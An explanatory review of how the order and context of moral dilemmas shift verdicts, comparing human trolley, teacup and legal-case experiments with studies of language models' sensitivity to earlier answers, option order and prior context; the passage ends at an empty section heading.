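# Order and Context Effects When Language Models Judge Moral Dilemmas in Sequence

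## What is an order effect in moral judgment, and what does "earlier" mean for a language model?

Trolley dilemmas are short imagined cases about whether someone may kill one person to save several. Philosophers use them to test moral principles, and psychologists use them to find out which features of a case affect people's judgments. Two of the cases are used most often. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track where one person stands. In the Push case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into its path, which kills that person and saves the five.

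An order effect is a difference in judgment that comes from a case's place in a sequence rather than from its content. Trolley problems provide an example. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley in a 1967 article, and Judith Jarvis Thomson added the footbridge in 1976. One person dies and five live in both cases, yet people tend to accept pulling the lever (Switch) and reject pushing someone off the footbridge (Push). People also approve of Switch less often when they have just judged Push. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) reviews an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello in which 94% of participants called pulling the lever acceptable when Switch came first, and 78% did so when Push came first.

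Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show some of the human pattern when they judge the same cases. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), the models judged the lever and footbridge cases differently, as people tend to. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), all five models called pulling the lever permissible and labelled their reasoning utilitarian. Each prompt contained only one scenario, so the study doesn't show how the models would judge the lever case if the footbridge case appeared above it.

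### Case-order effects and context effects

A case-order effect occurs when the verdict on a case depends on whether case A comes before or after case B. A context effect occurs when a case gets a different verdict after other text than it gets alone. The other text can be another dilemma, a user's opinion, or a remark about the weather.

Researchers use the phrase "order effect" for both order effects and context effects as defined above. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compares sequences, and reports that participants responded differently to the same pair of scenarios in the order AB than in the order BA. Wiegmann and colleagues speak of an order effect when people judge a case differently right after another case than they do in isolation, which is a context effect by the definitions above. The two effects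 often occur together, which is probably why few people separate them. The invented approval rates below show when one occurs without the other.

| How the cases reach the judge | Case | Alone | First of two | Second of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with a verdict after each | Switch | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| One at a time, with a verdict after each | Push | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both in one prompt, verdicts at the end | Switch | 90% | 70% | 70% |
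| Both in one prompt, verdicts at the end | Push | 20% | 30% | 10% |

When the cases come one at a time, nothing precedes the first case, so its approval rate should equal the rate when it is judged alone, apart from chance variation. Approval of Switch then drops from 90% to 70% after Push, and this drop is both a case-order effect and a context effect. Wiegmann and colleagues ran their experiment this way, on a computer that showed one dilemma at a time so that participants couldn't go back and revise their answers. Chance still affects the ratings in practice. People who saw only their version of Switch gave it an average rating of 4.45 on a six-point scale, while a different group who saw it first in a series gave it 4.08.

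A researcher can easily put both cases into one prompt and ask a language model for the verdicts at the end. The model then reads both cases before judging either, so the first case is no longer judged alone. In the invented figures, the presence of Push lowers approval of Switch to 70% in either position. Comparing the two orders therefore shows no difference, and the context effect appears only in a comparison with Switch judged alone.

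The figures for Push in the last row show the opposite pattern. Approval is 30% when Push comes first and 10% when it comes second, a case-order effect of 20 percentage points. But the mean of the two is 20%, the same as when Push is judged alone, so pooling the orders before comparing them with the isolated case hides the context effect. Whenever two orders give different verdicts, at least one must differ from the verdict alone, so a case-order effect can occur without a context effect only when the orders are averaged.

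### What counts as earlier for a model

A person who has just judged Push may carry a feeling or a half-formed principle over to the next case. What a language model can carry over depends on how it produces an answer, which Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do large language models rank moral values?* A model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words, single characters or numbers. Given a string of tokens, it assigns every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling step selects one token and appends it to the string, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

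The string is the model's context, and the context window is the string's maximum length. Apart from the context, only the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, shape the probabilities. The weights may well hold a lot of information about trolley cases. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) includes a prompt that describes the whole scene, in case the words "You know the Trolley Problem" would only trigger trained defaults. But the weights are the same whether Switch comes before or after Push, so although they determine how the model responds to each order, any difference between the two orders must come from the text.

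A session is one conversation with its own context, and models keep nothing from one fresh session to the next. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers building on its Claude models, the interface is stateless by default even within a session, so the program must send the full conversation history with every request. A model judging the fifth dilemma in a chat therefore receives the first four again as text, along with its answers to them.

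Google's *Manage application history* describes the same arrangement and explains that the history has to fit into the context window, so an application may send only the latest exchanges or a summary of the older ones. In a long series of dilemmas, the model may therefore receive only a brief summary of the first case, or nothing about it, while the user can still scroll up and read it.

Some systems carry information over from earlier requests, so a new request doesn't always start from nothing, but the model still receives that information as part of its context. Anthropic is testing "threads", in which its servers hold the conversation and the program sends only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Some chat products have a memory feature that saves notes from past conversations and inserts them into new ones.

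So for a language model, "earlier" means "further up in the text". One consequence is that the earlier verdict need not be real. Anthropic tells programmers that they may write the previous assistant messages themselves, and some prompts in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) end with a note that the model's previous answer to the question was 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. The model receives the same text whether or not it ever gave that answer. To do the same with people, an experimenter would have to lie to them about what they had said a minute ago, and most of them would notice.

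In same-conversation administration, a researcher puts all the cases into one context, so the model's input for each new case includes the earlier questions and answers. In separate-session administration, each case goes into a fresh context, so a case-order effect can appear only by chance. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), on medical decisions, used a single chat session for each scenario and its questions, then repeated the work with independent single questions for all 19 model configurations to check whether the format had mattered.

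A model judges a dilemma alone when its context contains no other dilemma, though the context nearly always contains other text. This text usually includes instructions on how to answer, and often a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places at the top of the context. For example, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, gave every model they tested the system prompt "You are a model capable of reasoning".

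The same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, because the model outputs probabilities and each answer is sampled from them. A setting called temperature controls how closely the sampling follows those probabilities. If a model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.8 for the Switch case, two runs of the identical prompt will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, or about one time in three. A verdict flip (approval turning into disapproval, or the reverse) between one run of Switch alone and one run of Switch after Push is therefore very little evidence of an order effect.

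This noise can also depend on the verdict. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between an honest and a deceptive option, and sampled their reasoning five separate times for each dilemma. Recommendations to deceive often changed to honest ones on another sample, while honest recommendations seldom changed. If the same holds for trolley verdicts, the case with the less stable verdict will flip more often whatever comes before it, and a careless reader could mistake that for an order effect on that case alone.

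Researchers deal with the noise in several ways. The replication in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* ran its original prompts 1,000 times in each condition. Tennant and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so that the model picks the most probable token, and also fixed the random seed, because commercial services are not fully repeatable even at temperature 0. Wasson and colleagues skipped sampling and took the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the model. This method can detect a small shift that a count of verdicts would miss, but it only works when the provider discloses the probabilities, which ruled out Claude, and they had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

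### Four things that can change places

Researchers can vary several kinds of order besides the order of cases. Case order is the order in which whole dilemmas appear, each of which gets its own verdict. Option order is the order of the possible answers to a single question, such as "Answer only with Yes or No" versus "Answer only with No or Yes". Argument order is the order of reasons or facts within one case, such as whether the description gives an act's harm before or after its benefits. Turn order is how material is arranged across the messages of a conversation, including whether it arrives in one message or several.

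Studies often use "order effect" or "presentation order" for any of the four, so a reader can learn little from the phrase in a title or abstract. Wiegmann and colleagues distinguish "within-scenario" effects, which concern the order of information in one case, from "between-scenarios" effects, and study only the latter. Tennant and colleagues use "order" to mean the sequence of one argument for an act and one against it, and treat the spread over turns as a separate factor, "duration".

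Wasson and colleagues test option order, although their study is harder to classify because the options are themselves small moral cases and the paper cites human findings on scenario order. Their prompt describes two wrongs as Situation 1 and Situation 2 and asks which is morally worse. What they call "presentation order" is the choice of which wrong to list first. The model answers one question with both situations in its context, so no verdict comes before another.

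Earlier turns are the easiest to confuse with something else. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, gave 11 models a choice between keeping money and sparing another person electric shocks. The models kept £0.36 on average when they answered once about the whole situation, and £7.28 when they decided trial by trial. The question also changed, from "What would you choose to do?" to "How much do you choose to spend this trial?", so the gap does not isolate an effect of earlier decisions on later ones. The order of cases did not change either, since the dilemma was the same throughout.

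A finding about one of these orders does not carry over to another. In the experiment by Tennant and colleagues, swapping the arguments for and against an act reliably shifted the average judgment when the arguments came in separate turns, but not when both came in one message. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model on moral argument until its answers no longer depended on the order of the options, but rewording of the dilemma and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, remained problems.

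Option order and dilemma order may also affect models through different mechanisms. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, points out that "no" in a yes/no question is at once a verdict, a particular token and the last option. A model can therefore lean towards "no" because of the question's layout, without any change in what one would call a moral view. When one dilemma follows another, the model can also draw on the facts of the earlier dilemma, usually a verdict on it, and perhaps reasons for that verdict. Yuan and colleagues found that their models leaned towards whichever option came last, but they list not testing dilemmas in sequence among their study's limitations. Their result on options does not provide an estimate of the size or direction of Push's effect on Switch.

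## What do experiments on people show, and what explains them?

In experiments, people approve of Switch less after judging Push, but their verdict on Push stays about the same whichever case comes first. This is called an asymmetric order effect. It is also an example of assimilation, because the verdict on Switch moves towards the earlier verdict on Push. A move away from the earlier verdict is called contrast. Trolley experiments have mostly found one-way assimilation, and psychologists have shaped their explanations to fit it, so those explanations have difficulty with cases that behave differently.

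### Switch moves and Push hardly does

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people series of dilemmas in one order or the reverse and asked them to rate their agreement with the proposed act from −5 to +5. The first series began with Switch, followed by two medical cases in which saving five patients means killing a healthy person for his organs or giving him a fatal brain scan. Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases, whose ratings hardly changed. The second series contained only trolley cases. Order affected ratings of Switch and of a case in which a button makes the trolley jump onto a bridge and run over someone standing there, but not ratings of Push.

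These comparisons come from a case-by-case reanalysis by Wiegmann and colleagues. Petrinovich and O'Neill more cautiously reported that order affected the series with a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two others. Testing every case after the fact can turn up differences by chance, but the reanalysis found that order changed the ratings of four of the eleven dilemmas. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce a difference in about one in twenty.

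Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*, gave Switch and Push to 62 law students in Italy, 35 of whom read Switch first. Of those 35, 33 (94%) approved of Switch, compared with 21 of the 27 (78%) who read Push first. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence on its own. Approval of Push was 46% after Switch and 48% when Push came first.

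The students also said whether the person who pulls the lever intentionally kills the one on the side track. Of those who read Switch first, 29% said yes, compared with 59% of those who had already judged Push. So judging Push first seems to change how people describe the act in Switch, as well as whether they approve of it.

Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, mainly tested whether people's stated principles predict their verdicts on trolley cases, but she also included a comparison with isolated cases, which many order experiments lack. Of her 336 participants, mostly Berkeley undergraduates, a third judged only Switch, a third judged only Push, and a third read both cases before judging either. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 meant "definitely" permissible, Switch alone averaged 4.42 and Push alone 2.39. Among people who read both, the averages were slightly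 closer together, at 4.20 and 2.63.

The 4.20 for Switch combines both orders. People who saw Switch first rated it 4.59 on average, and people who saw Push first rated it 3.80. Lombrozo reports no such gap for Push.

Wiegmann and colleagues tried to produce a larger effect. They suspected that people transfer a verdict more readily between similar cases, so they put three cases between Push and Switch that introduced the differences gradually. In each case the act saved three people, rather than five, and killed one. Fifty participants at the University of Göttingen judged the series, half starting with Push and half with Switch. The table gives the share who disagreed with the proposed act (a rating of 3 or lower out of 6). The "alone" column comes from 100 other students, who judged one case each.

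| Case | Alone | Series starting with Switch | Series starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Trap | 40% | 52% | 80% |
| Redirect | 30% | 40% | 72% |
| Run Over | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Switch | 15% | 32% | 68% |

The average rating of Switch fell from 4.08 to 2.68 when people saw Push first, crossing the midpoint of the scale, while Push averaged 2.16 in both orders. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, 17 also rejected Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 went on to disapprove of Push. Trap's rating also fell, although it was slightly below the midpoint even when people rated Trap alone. So people need not approve of a case for its rating to shift. It may be enough that they find it less bad than the case before it.

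Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, makes these effects roughly comparable. Calculated from the published averages, the drop in Switch is about 0.95 for the Göttingen series and 0.63 for Lombrozo's experiment. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found a drop of 0.60 among 162 participants who judged only the two standard cases, and 0.69 in a later experiment. The larger drop in the gradual Göttingen series fits the idea that similarity matters. But that series had 50 participants, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.4 and 1.5, a range that includes all the other estimates. Wiegmann and colleagues left a direct test of similarity to future work.

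### Three explanations and what each predicts

People may want their answers to be consistent. The philosopher Peter Unger, as summarised by Lanteri and colleagues, thought this wish makes answers to new trolley cases depend partly on whether someone has already met the standard one. But a wish for consistency should affect answers in both orders. If it lowers approval of Switch after Push, it should also raise approval of Push after Switch, and in the trolley experiments it doesn't.

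A defender of this explanation can reply that people find Push so plainly wrong that nothing will shift them. But nearly half of the Italian students accepted Push, so many of them could have been swayed, and the approval rate still barely changed with the order. With 62 students, though, the experiment could have missed a modest shift. Lombrozo's result raises another difficulty, because her participants already knew both cases when they gave their first answer. Anyone who only wanted two matching answers could have matched them in either order. A pull towards one's own previous answer could still explain her result if people answered in the order in which they had read the cases.

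Wiegmann and colleagues suggest a variant that does predict an asymmetry. People seem to need a reason to forbid an action but usually not to permit one. Someone who first judges the push wrong may think "you must not kill an innocent person", keep that rule in mind, and then conclude that it also forbids pulling the lever. Someone who first judges that pulling the lever is permissible needs no rule, so they have none to apply to the push. Their experiment recorded only ratings, so it can't show whether participants had any such rule in mind.

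Lanteri and colleagues prefer an explanation based on emotion. Brain-imaging work by Joshua Greene and others found that cases like Push engage regions associated with emotion more than cases like Switch do. On this view, Push produces an aversion that lingers and affects judgments of the next case. In the reverse order, calm reasoning about the lever can't prevent the strong reaction to Push a moment later. This would explain the asymmetry. Lanteri and colleagues suggest that the emotion also explains the answers about intention, because it would make people more alert to features such as intent. The explanation can be tested, since it implies that there should be no order effect without a strong emotional reaction to the first case.

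Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed the third explanation in 2014, and Mihailov and colleagues set it out step by step. On this account, people represent a dilemma as a causal model, a mental map of what leads to what. In Push, a single chain runs from the push to the one person's death, which stops the trolley and saves the five. In Switch, one path leads from the lever to the rescue and another leads from the lever to the death.

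People also focus on one path by default in each case. In Push, they focus on the path from the act to the death. Switch has a path of that kind too, so people who judge Push first can carry that focus over and pay more attention to the death on the side track, which they would normally treat as a side effect. In Switch, they focus on the path from the act to the rescue. Push has no separate path of that kind, because the act saves people only by causing the death, so the focus can't carry over and the verdict on Push doesn't change.

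Wiegmann and Waldmann tested the causal-model account against the emotion account with a changed footbridge case, in which the agent pushes the five people off the tracks to safety and the trolley then kills someone further along. The emotion account predicts that aversion left over from Push will lower approval of this case too. The causal-model account predicts no effect, because neither case has an ambiguous structure that the path highlighted by the other could map onto. They found no order effect. Mihailov and colleagues, who include Wiegmann, cite this result in favour of the causal-model account but add that one example can't support a strong conclusion.

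### Teacups instead of people

Mihailov and colleagues then tried to remove as much emotion as they could. They first replaced the push with a remote-controlled trapdoor, so that nobody has to touch the victim. The gap between the trapdoor case and Switch was larger when Switch came first (d = 0.52) than when the trapdoor came first (d = 0.24). This difference was statistically significant, but order did not significantly change judgments of either case on its own. They count this as an order effect without personal force, which is a generous reading, and dropping someone through a trapdoor is still an emotional act.

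The teacup experiments are a cleaner test. In the lever version, a toy train is about to break five cups, and the agent can divert it to a track where it will break one. In the Push version, a toy truck threatens the cups, and the agent can stop it only by throwing a cup at it. These cases have the same causal structures as Switch and Push, but few people get upset about a cup. One group of 333 people judged whether the agent had broken a household rule against breaking teacups, and another group of 311 judged whether the agent should take the action. In a further experiment with 310 people, Mihailov and colleagues asked both kinds of question about human victims.

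| Victims | "Should the agent do it?" | "Did the agent break the rule?" |
|---|---|---|
| People | Switch becomes less acceptable after Push; Push does not move | Switch looks more like a breach after Push (borderline, p = 0.053); Push does not move |
| Teacups | Each case moves towards the one before it | No order effect |

The emotion account has trouble explaining why, in the teacup cases, diverting the train became less acceptable after throwing a cup (d = 0.45), since there was little or no aversion to carry over. The causal-model account also fails here. The causal maps are the same as in the trolley cases, so the rating of only one case should have changed, whichever question people answered. But throwing a cup also became more acceptable after diverting the train (d = 0.27), and neither rating changed when people answered the question about the rule.

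Mihailov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their results favour the causal-model account overall. They suggest that causal paths matter less when the victims are objects, because objects have no rights and people look mainly at the outcome. That may well be true, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and it would explain the absence of an order effect better than it explains the symmetrical effect they found, which they call a puzzle. If people wanted to be consistent, their verdicts would be expected to shift in both directions, and here people approved strongly of both acts, so no firm conviction prevented this. Of the three explanations, consistency best fits the teacup verdicts about what the agent should do, even though it fits the trolley cases worst.

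### Legal cases that move apart

Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, applied the method to legal decisions in five studies with 1,023 participants. Three of the studies tested whether a verdict depends on the case before it. In the first, 199 people imagined being a judge who must decide whether a patient may lawfully end his life in hospital so that others can receive his organs. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 61 of 98 participants (62%) granted the application, compared with 39 of 101 (39%) when it followed the depression case, which is assimilation, as with Switch after Push.

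The depression case was expected to be stable, and its average acceptability did not change significantly. But 9% of participants granted it after the multiple sclerosis case, compared with 21% when it came first, a significant difference. If anything, judgments of the depression case moved away from those of the multiple sclerosis case, which was more acceptable.

The second study produced a clear case of contrast. About 200 people judged two killings in a lifeboat, which Troop and Lagnado adapted from an English murder trial of 1884. In the apprentice case, the captain and mate of a starving crew secretly decide to kill and eat the apprentice while he sleeps. In the captain case, all three draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how reasonable it was for the killers to plead that circumstances had forced them. The apprentice case scored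 51.5 when it came first and 36.2 after the captain case, so people found the plea less reasonable after judging the more acceptable killing. The captain case scored 69.3 when it came first and 64.4 when it came second, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A third study, with 300 people, found the same shift as a context effect. The conviction rate in the apprentice case was 71% when people judged it alone and 92% when they judged it after the captain case.

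In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci found that people judged the same misdeed more leniently when it appeared in a list of worse ones. This contrast effect would make Switch look better after Push, but Switch actually looks worse. Contrast does fit the lifeboat case, where killing a sleeping boy looks worse next to a fair lottery.

Troop and Lagnado thought salience might explain the pattern. The captain case might make people notice that the crew in the apprentice case could have chosen the victim fairly. If so, other ways of drawing attention to this should have the same effect. They tried three, and none changed the conviction rate significantly. Convictions rose only from 71% to 75% when a prosecutor mentioned in neutral terms that the crew could have drawn lots. Among 114 students, 72% convicted whether they discussed the case in small groups or decided alone. When the prosecutor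 told the story of the whaling ship *Essex*, whose shipwrecked crew did draw lots, 68% convicted, compared with 63% after a neutral speech.

The three failures are not equally strong evidence. Only 37% of the people who read the *Essex* story later named a fairer way of choosing as something the accused could have done, against 9% in the comparison group. The captain case had raised convictions by 21 percentage points, so if awareness of a fair procedure were the whole cause, 28 points more awareness should raise convictions by about 6 points. The observed rise was 5, and two hundred people are too few to distinguish that from no effect. The group discussions are hard to interpret because nobody recorded them, and the groups may never have thought of a lottery. The prosecutor's plain statement is the best test, because everyone in that condition had it in front of them. It lowered ratings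 of reasonableness by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, against 0.74 for the captain case. So the information alone seems to have much less effect than judging another case that contains it.

### Which explanations survive

None of the explanations covers all the results. The causal-model account has the best record on trolley cases with human victims. It predicts which case's judgments will shift, and it correctly predicted that judgments of the changed footbridge case would not. But it explains little outside these cases. The account depends on a contrast between a fork and a chain, which is missing from both the organ-donation pair and the lifeboat pair. The two organ-donation cases differ only in the patient's illness, and in both lifeboat cases the victim's death is the means by which the others survive. Yet judgments of one case in each pair shifted.

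Emotion can't be a necessary cause, because the order effect also appeared with the teacups. Mihailov and colleagues still give emotion a smaller role, in helping to determine how bad a case looks by default and so how much there is to carry over. Consistency fits the multiple sclerosis verdicts and the teacup verdicts about what the agent should do. It can also explain most of the trolley results if we assume that people don't change their verdicts on the cases they feel surest about. It can't explain the lifeboat result, where the second verdict moved away from the first. One case may still make a feature of the next salient, provided that salience means more than being told a fact.

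The legal results also have a simpler possible explanation, which is that people become more severe once they have considered one death. In the first two legal studies, all four cases got a lower average rating in second place than in first, although two of the drops were too small to rule out chance. Greater severity would look like assimilation when the milder case comes second, and like contrast when the worse one does. It would also fit the results for Switch, and perhaps for Push, which people already rate near the bottom of the scale. It doesn't fit the teacup cases, where throwing a cup became more acceptable in second place, but nobody dies in those. To test this explanation, a study would need to begin with a killing that people neither clearly accept nor clearly reject, and check whether the rating of the next case still falls.

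## Does judging one dilemma change a model's verdict on the next?

Nobody seems to have run the direct test on a language model. It would present a model with Switch and then Push in one conversation, present Push and then Switch in another, and compare the verdicts. A search of the main preprint server for AI research found no such experiment, though one may have been published elsewhere.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* tries seven wordings of the lever case and four of the footbridge case, and labels one wording "reversed order". That wording reverses only the answer options, and each prompt contains a single case, so the study does not test whether one verdict affects the next. Yuan and colleagues cite Parducci's contrast effect as a reason order might matter, but they did not test dilemmas in sequence either. The contrast effect and the human trolley results suggest opposite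 shifts in the verdict on Switch after Push, so a model trained on human writing could plausibly shift either way.

A direct test would also need a sensitive measure. All five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* judged pulling the lever permissible, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a confidence of only 3 out of 5. Suppose a model approves of Switch 99.9% of the time when it judges the case alone, and 95% of the time after Push. Its log-odds of approval, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), would drop sharply, from 6.9 to 2.9. But if a researcher ran the model ten times after Push, there would be about a 60% chance that all ten verdicts were "permissible", and counting verdicts would then show no order effect.

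### How one answer affects the next

The cleanest evidence that an earlier answer can shift a later one comes from questions unrelated to moral dilemmas. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) gave 22 models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" into the model's turn as the answer to the first question, then measured the log-odds of "Yes" on the second. The two conversations differ by one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from the first.

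The first answer shifted the second, sometimes towards itself and sometimes away, across 3,600 pairs about activities, foods, animals and social groups. Armstrong also traced the effect inside the networks. The difference between a model's internal states after "Yes" and after "No" points in much the same direction whatever the topic, and erasing that direction removed at least 83% of the effect in every model.

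The effect of this signal on the rest of the network varies a good deal between models. Armstrong nudged the internal state towards "Yes" and checked whether the next answer moved towards "No". It moved that way for 0–21% of questions in three base models, which have only learned to predict text, and for 14–49% in versions of the same models with further training as assistants. In one later release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the figure was 96%. Assistant training therefore seems to make contrast more common, and there is little reason to expect order effects to run in the same direction in all models.

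Armstrong's measure compares verdicts given after an earlier "Yes" with those given after an earlier "No", but has no baseline without an earlier question. It therefore can't show whether a "No" shifts the next verdict more than a "Yes" does, which matters for the asymmetry that people show on trolley cases. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) gives formulas for this. Suppose the second verdict repeats the first with probability r, and is otherwise what it would be alone. Approval of the second case is then r × (approval of the first) + (1 − r) × (approval of the second alone). Kang also covers repetition rates that differ between "yes" and "no". The table applies these formulas to invented figures, with approval of 90% for Switch alone and 20% for Push alone.

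| How the second verdict arises | Switch after Push | Push after Switch | Verdicts differ, Switch first | Verdicts differ, Push first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores the first verdict | 90% | 20% | 74% | 74% |
| It repeats the first verdict 20% of the time | 76% | 34% | 59% | 59% |
| It repeats a "no" 25% of the time, never a "yes" | 72% | 19.5% | 73.5% | 56% |

If a model simply repeats its previous verdict, both cases shift by 14 points, whereas people's judgments of trolley cases shift unequally. If only a "no" carries over, Switch falls by 18 points and Push hardly changes. This rule resembles Wiegmann and colleagues' suggestion that people need a reason to forbid an act but not to permit one. It requires neither emotion nor a causal map, so a model could show the human asymmetry for a quite shallow reason.

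The last two columns can distinguish the rules. Under plain repetition, the two verdicts disagree equally often in both orders, which Kang calls the QQ equality. Under the one-sided rule, the rates of disagreement differ, here by 17.5 points. Human opinion polls fit the QQ equality well. In 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest, and each man's rating moved towards the other's when it came second. Yet the two answers disagreed for 22.1% of respondents in one order and 22.5% in the other.

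Kang then ran both orders on a model, keeping its answers in the conversation, and found little to analyse because the model gave one answer with near certainty for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. The second answer therefore either stayed the same or flipped completely. Swapping the two answers' labels also changed several of the results. Kang concludes that researchers shouldn't treat a model's answer probabilities as if they were a population's survey responses. The pilot used only one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which was the outlier in Armstrong's data, so the flips are a poor guide to other systems.

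### When a question names the man first or the woman first

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found large order effects in moral ratings by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but none in the people they compared with the models. The task comes from experiments that Banaji and two colleagues published in 2019. In one scenario, a man and a woman have both put out a fire. The judge first states whether the man is less likely, equally likely or more likely than the woman to be a firefighter. Most firefighters are men, so "more likely" is the statistical answer and "equally likely" is the egalitarian one. The judge is then told that Person X called the man more likely, and rates this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The other two scenarios involve a butcher and a construction worker.

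Half of the prompts compared the man with the woman, and half compared the woman with the man. Vitali and Banaji report the effect of this order as eta-squared, the share (from 0 to 1) of variation in the average rating that the order accounts for, leaving out variation due to the other factors. The last column gives the shift in scale points, calculated from eta-squared and the spread of the ratings, which they also publish.

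| Judge | Ratings | Order (eta-squared) | Order × profession (eta-squared) | Average shift, in points out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 604 | 0.002 | 0.002 | about 0.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 630 | 0.116 | 0.285 | about 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 630 | 0.269 | 0.377 | about 0.6 |

Order matters 58 times as much for Claude as for people when measured by eta-squared, but the gap is much smaller in scale points. Eta-squared divides by the spread of the ratings, and the models' ratings vary less, with standard deviations from 0.14 to 1.03 against about 1.6 for people. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight human experiments on four older models and found that the models tended to exaggerate human effects, partly because their answers varied less. With 604 people whose ratings vary so widely, the true human shift could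 be as large as 0.4 points, so the human data do not rule out an order effect the size of Claude's average, though GPT-4o's does look larger. These figures don't settle whether such effects are larger in models than in people, which Wasson and colleagues also call unsettled.

The same statistics also imply that nearly all of Claude's average shift came from the firefighter scenario, where its ratings moved by about one point, and most of GPT-4o's came from the construction-worker scenario, where they moved by between 1.2 and 1.6 points. Each model's first answer also varied most in that scenario. Claude called the man "more likely" in 61% of the firefighter runs and in 1% or fewer of the others. GPT-4o did so in 44% of the construction-worker runs and in at most 4% of the others. In a separate scenario about a doctor, both models answered "equally likely" every time, and order made no significant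 difference to their ratings.

One possible explanation is that the order of the names influences the model's first answer, and the model then rates Person X to match that answer. If so, part of the result is an effect of an earlier verdict on a later one. Checking this would require splitting the ratings by the first answer. Either way, the result is not a case-order effect, because only the order of the wording within the comparison changed.

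Another experiment by Vitali and Banaji did change the order of whole questions. The model is told that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. It estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, learns that the man (or the woman) performed surgery, and estimates again. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, before or after the other questions. When the surgery percentages came first, all 210 of Claude's final estimates were exactly 100%. When they came last, the median was 95%.

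Vitali and Banaji measure the order effect with a rank correlation that is 0 when the two orders give similar answers and 1 when every answer in one order exceeds every answer in the other. It was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people. The effect reflects well on the models here, because they almost always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery, and a model that has said so should conclude that the surgeon is certainly the doctor. The inconsistent estimates came from the order in which the model had not yet stated that percentage.

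The same work allows a rough comparison between a moral verdict given alone and one given after a related task. In the last experiment, the models first estimated the chance that a man or a woman was an airline pilot, then did some unrelated trivia, and then rated Person X's claim about the doctor. Using statistics about men and women in the first task did not make the models more lenient toward Person X for doing the same. Claude's median rating was 1 with or without the earlier task, and GPT-4o's was 2. People's median was 1.75 without the task and between 3 and 4 on each of the four ratings after it.

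The human figures come from two separate experiments, so something other than the earlier task may explain the gap. If the earlier task does explain it, people showed a context effect here and the models did not. The question about the doctor, which the models answered immediately before the rating, may still have influenced them. In the version without the airline task, they always answered "equally likely", and their harsh ratings fit that answer.

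### A history of good or bad deeds

None of these experiments has a model judge one moral choice after another. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) comes closer by placing a story about someone's past good or bad conduct before a moral choice. The choice and its options stay the same while the history changes. The history shifted the choices of most of the eight models. The shift in the probability of the moral option ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval of 6.8 to 24.6 for the largest. When the same history belonged to a different named person, its effect shrank in four models, but the history still shifted choices in three.

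These shifts mostly count as assimilation, because good conduct in the past makes the good option more likely. But the asymmetry is the opposite of the one in the trolley experiments, where the case that people condemn is the one that affects the next verdict. Here, adding more good deeds generally raised the probability of the moral option further, while adding bad deeds did very little. One model, Qwen 7B, even became more likely to choose the moral option after a bad history, a shift that resembles compensation. Still, a story about conduct may work differently from a verdict on a case.

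### Five steps with rising stakes

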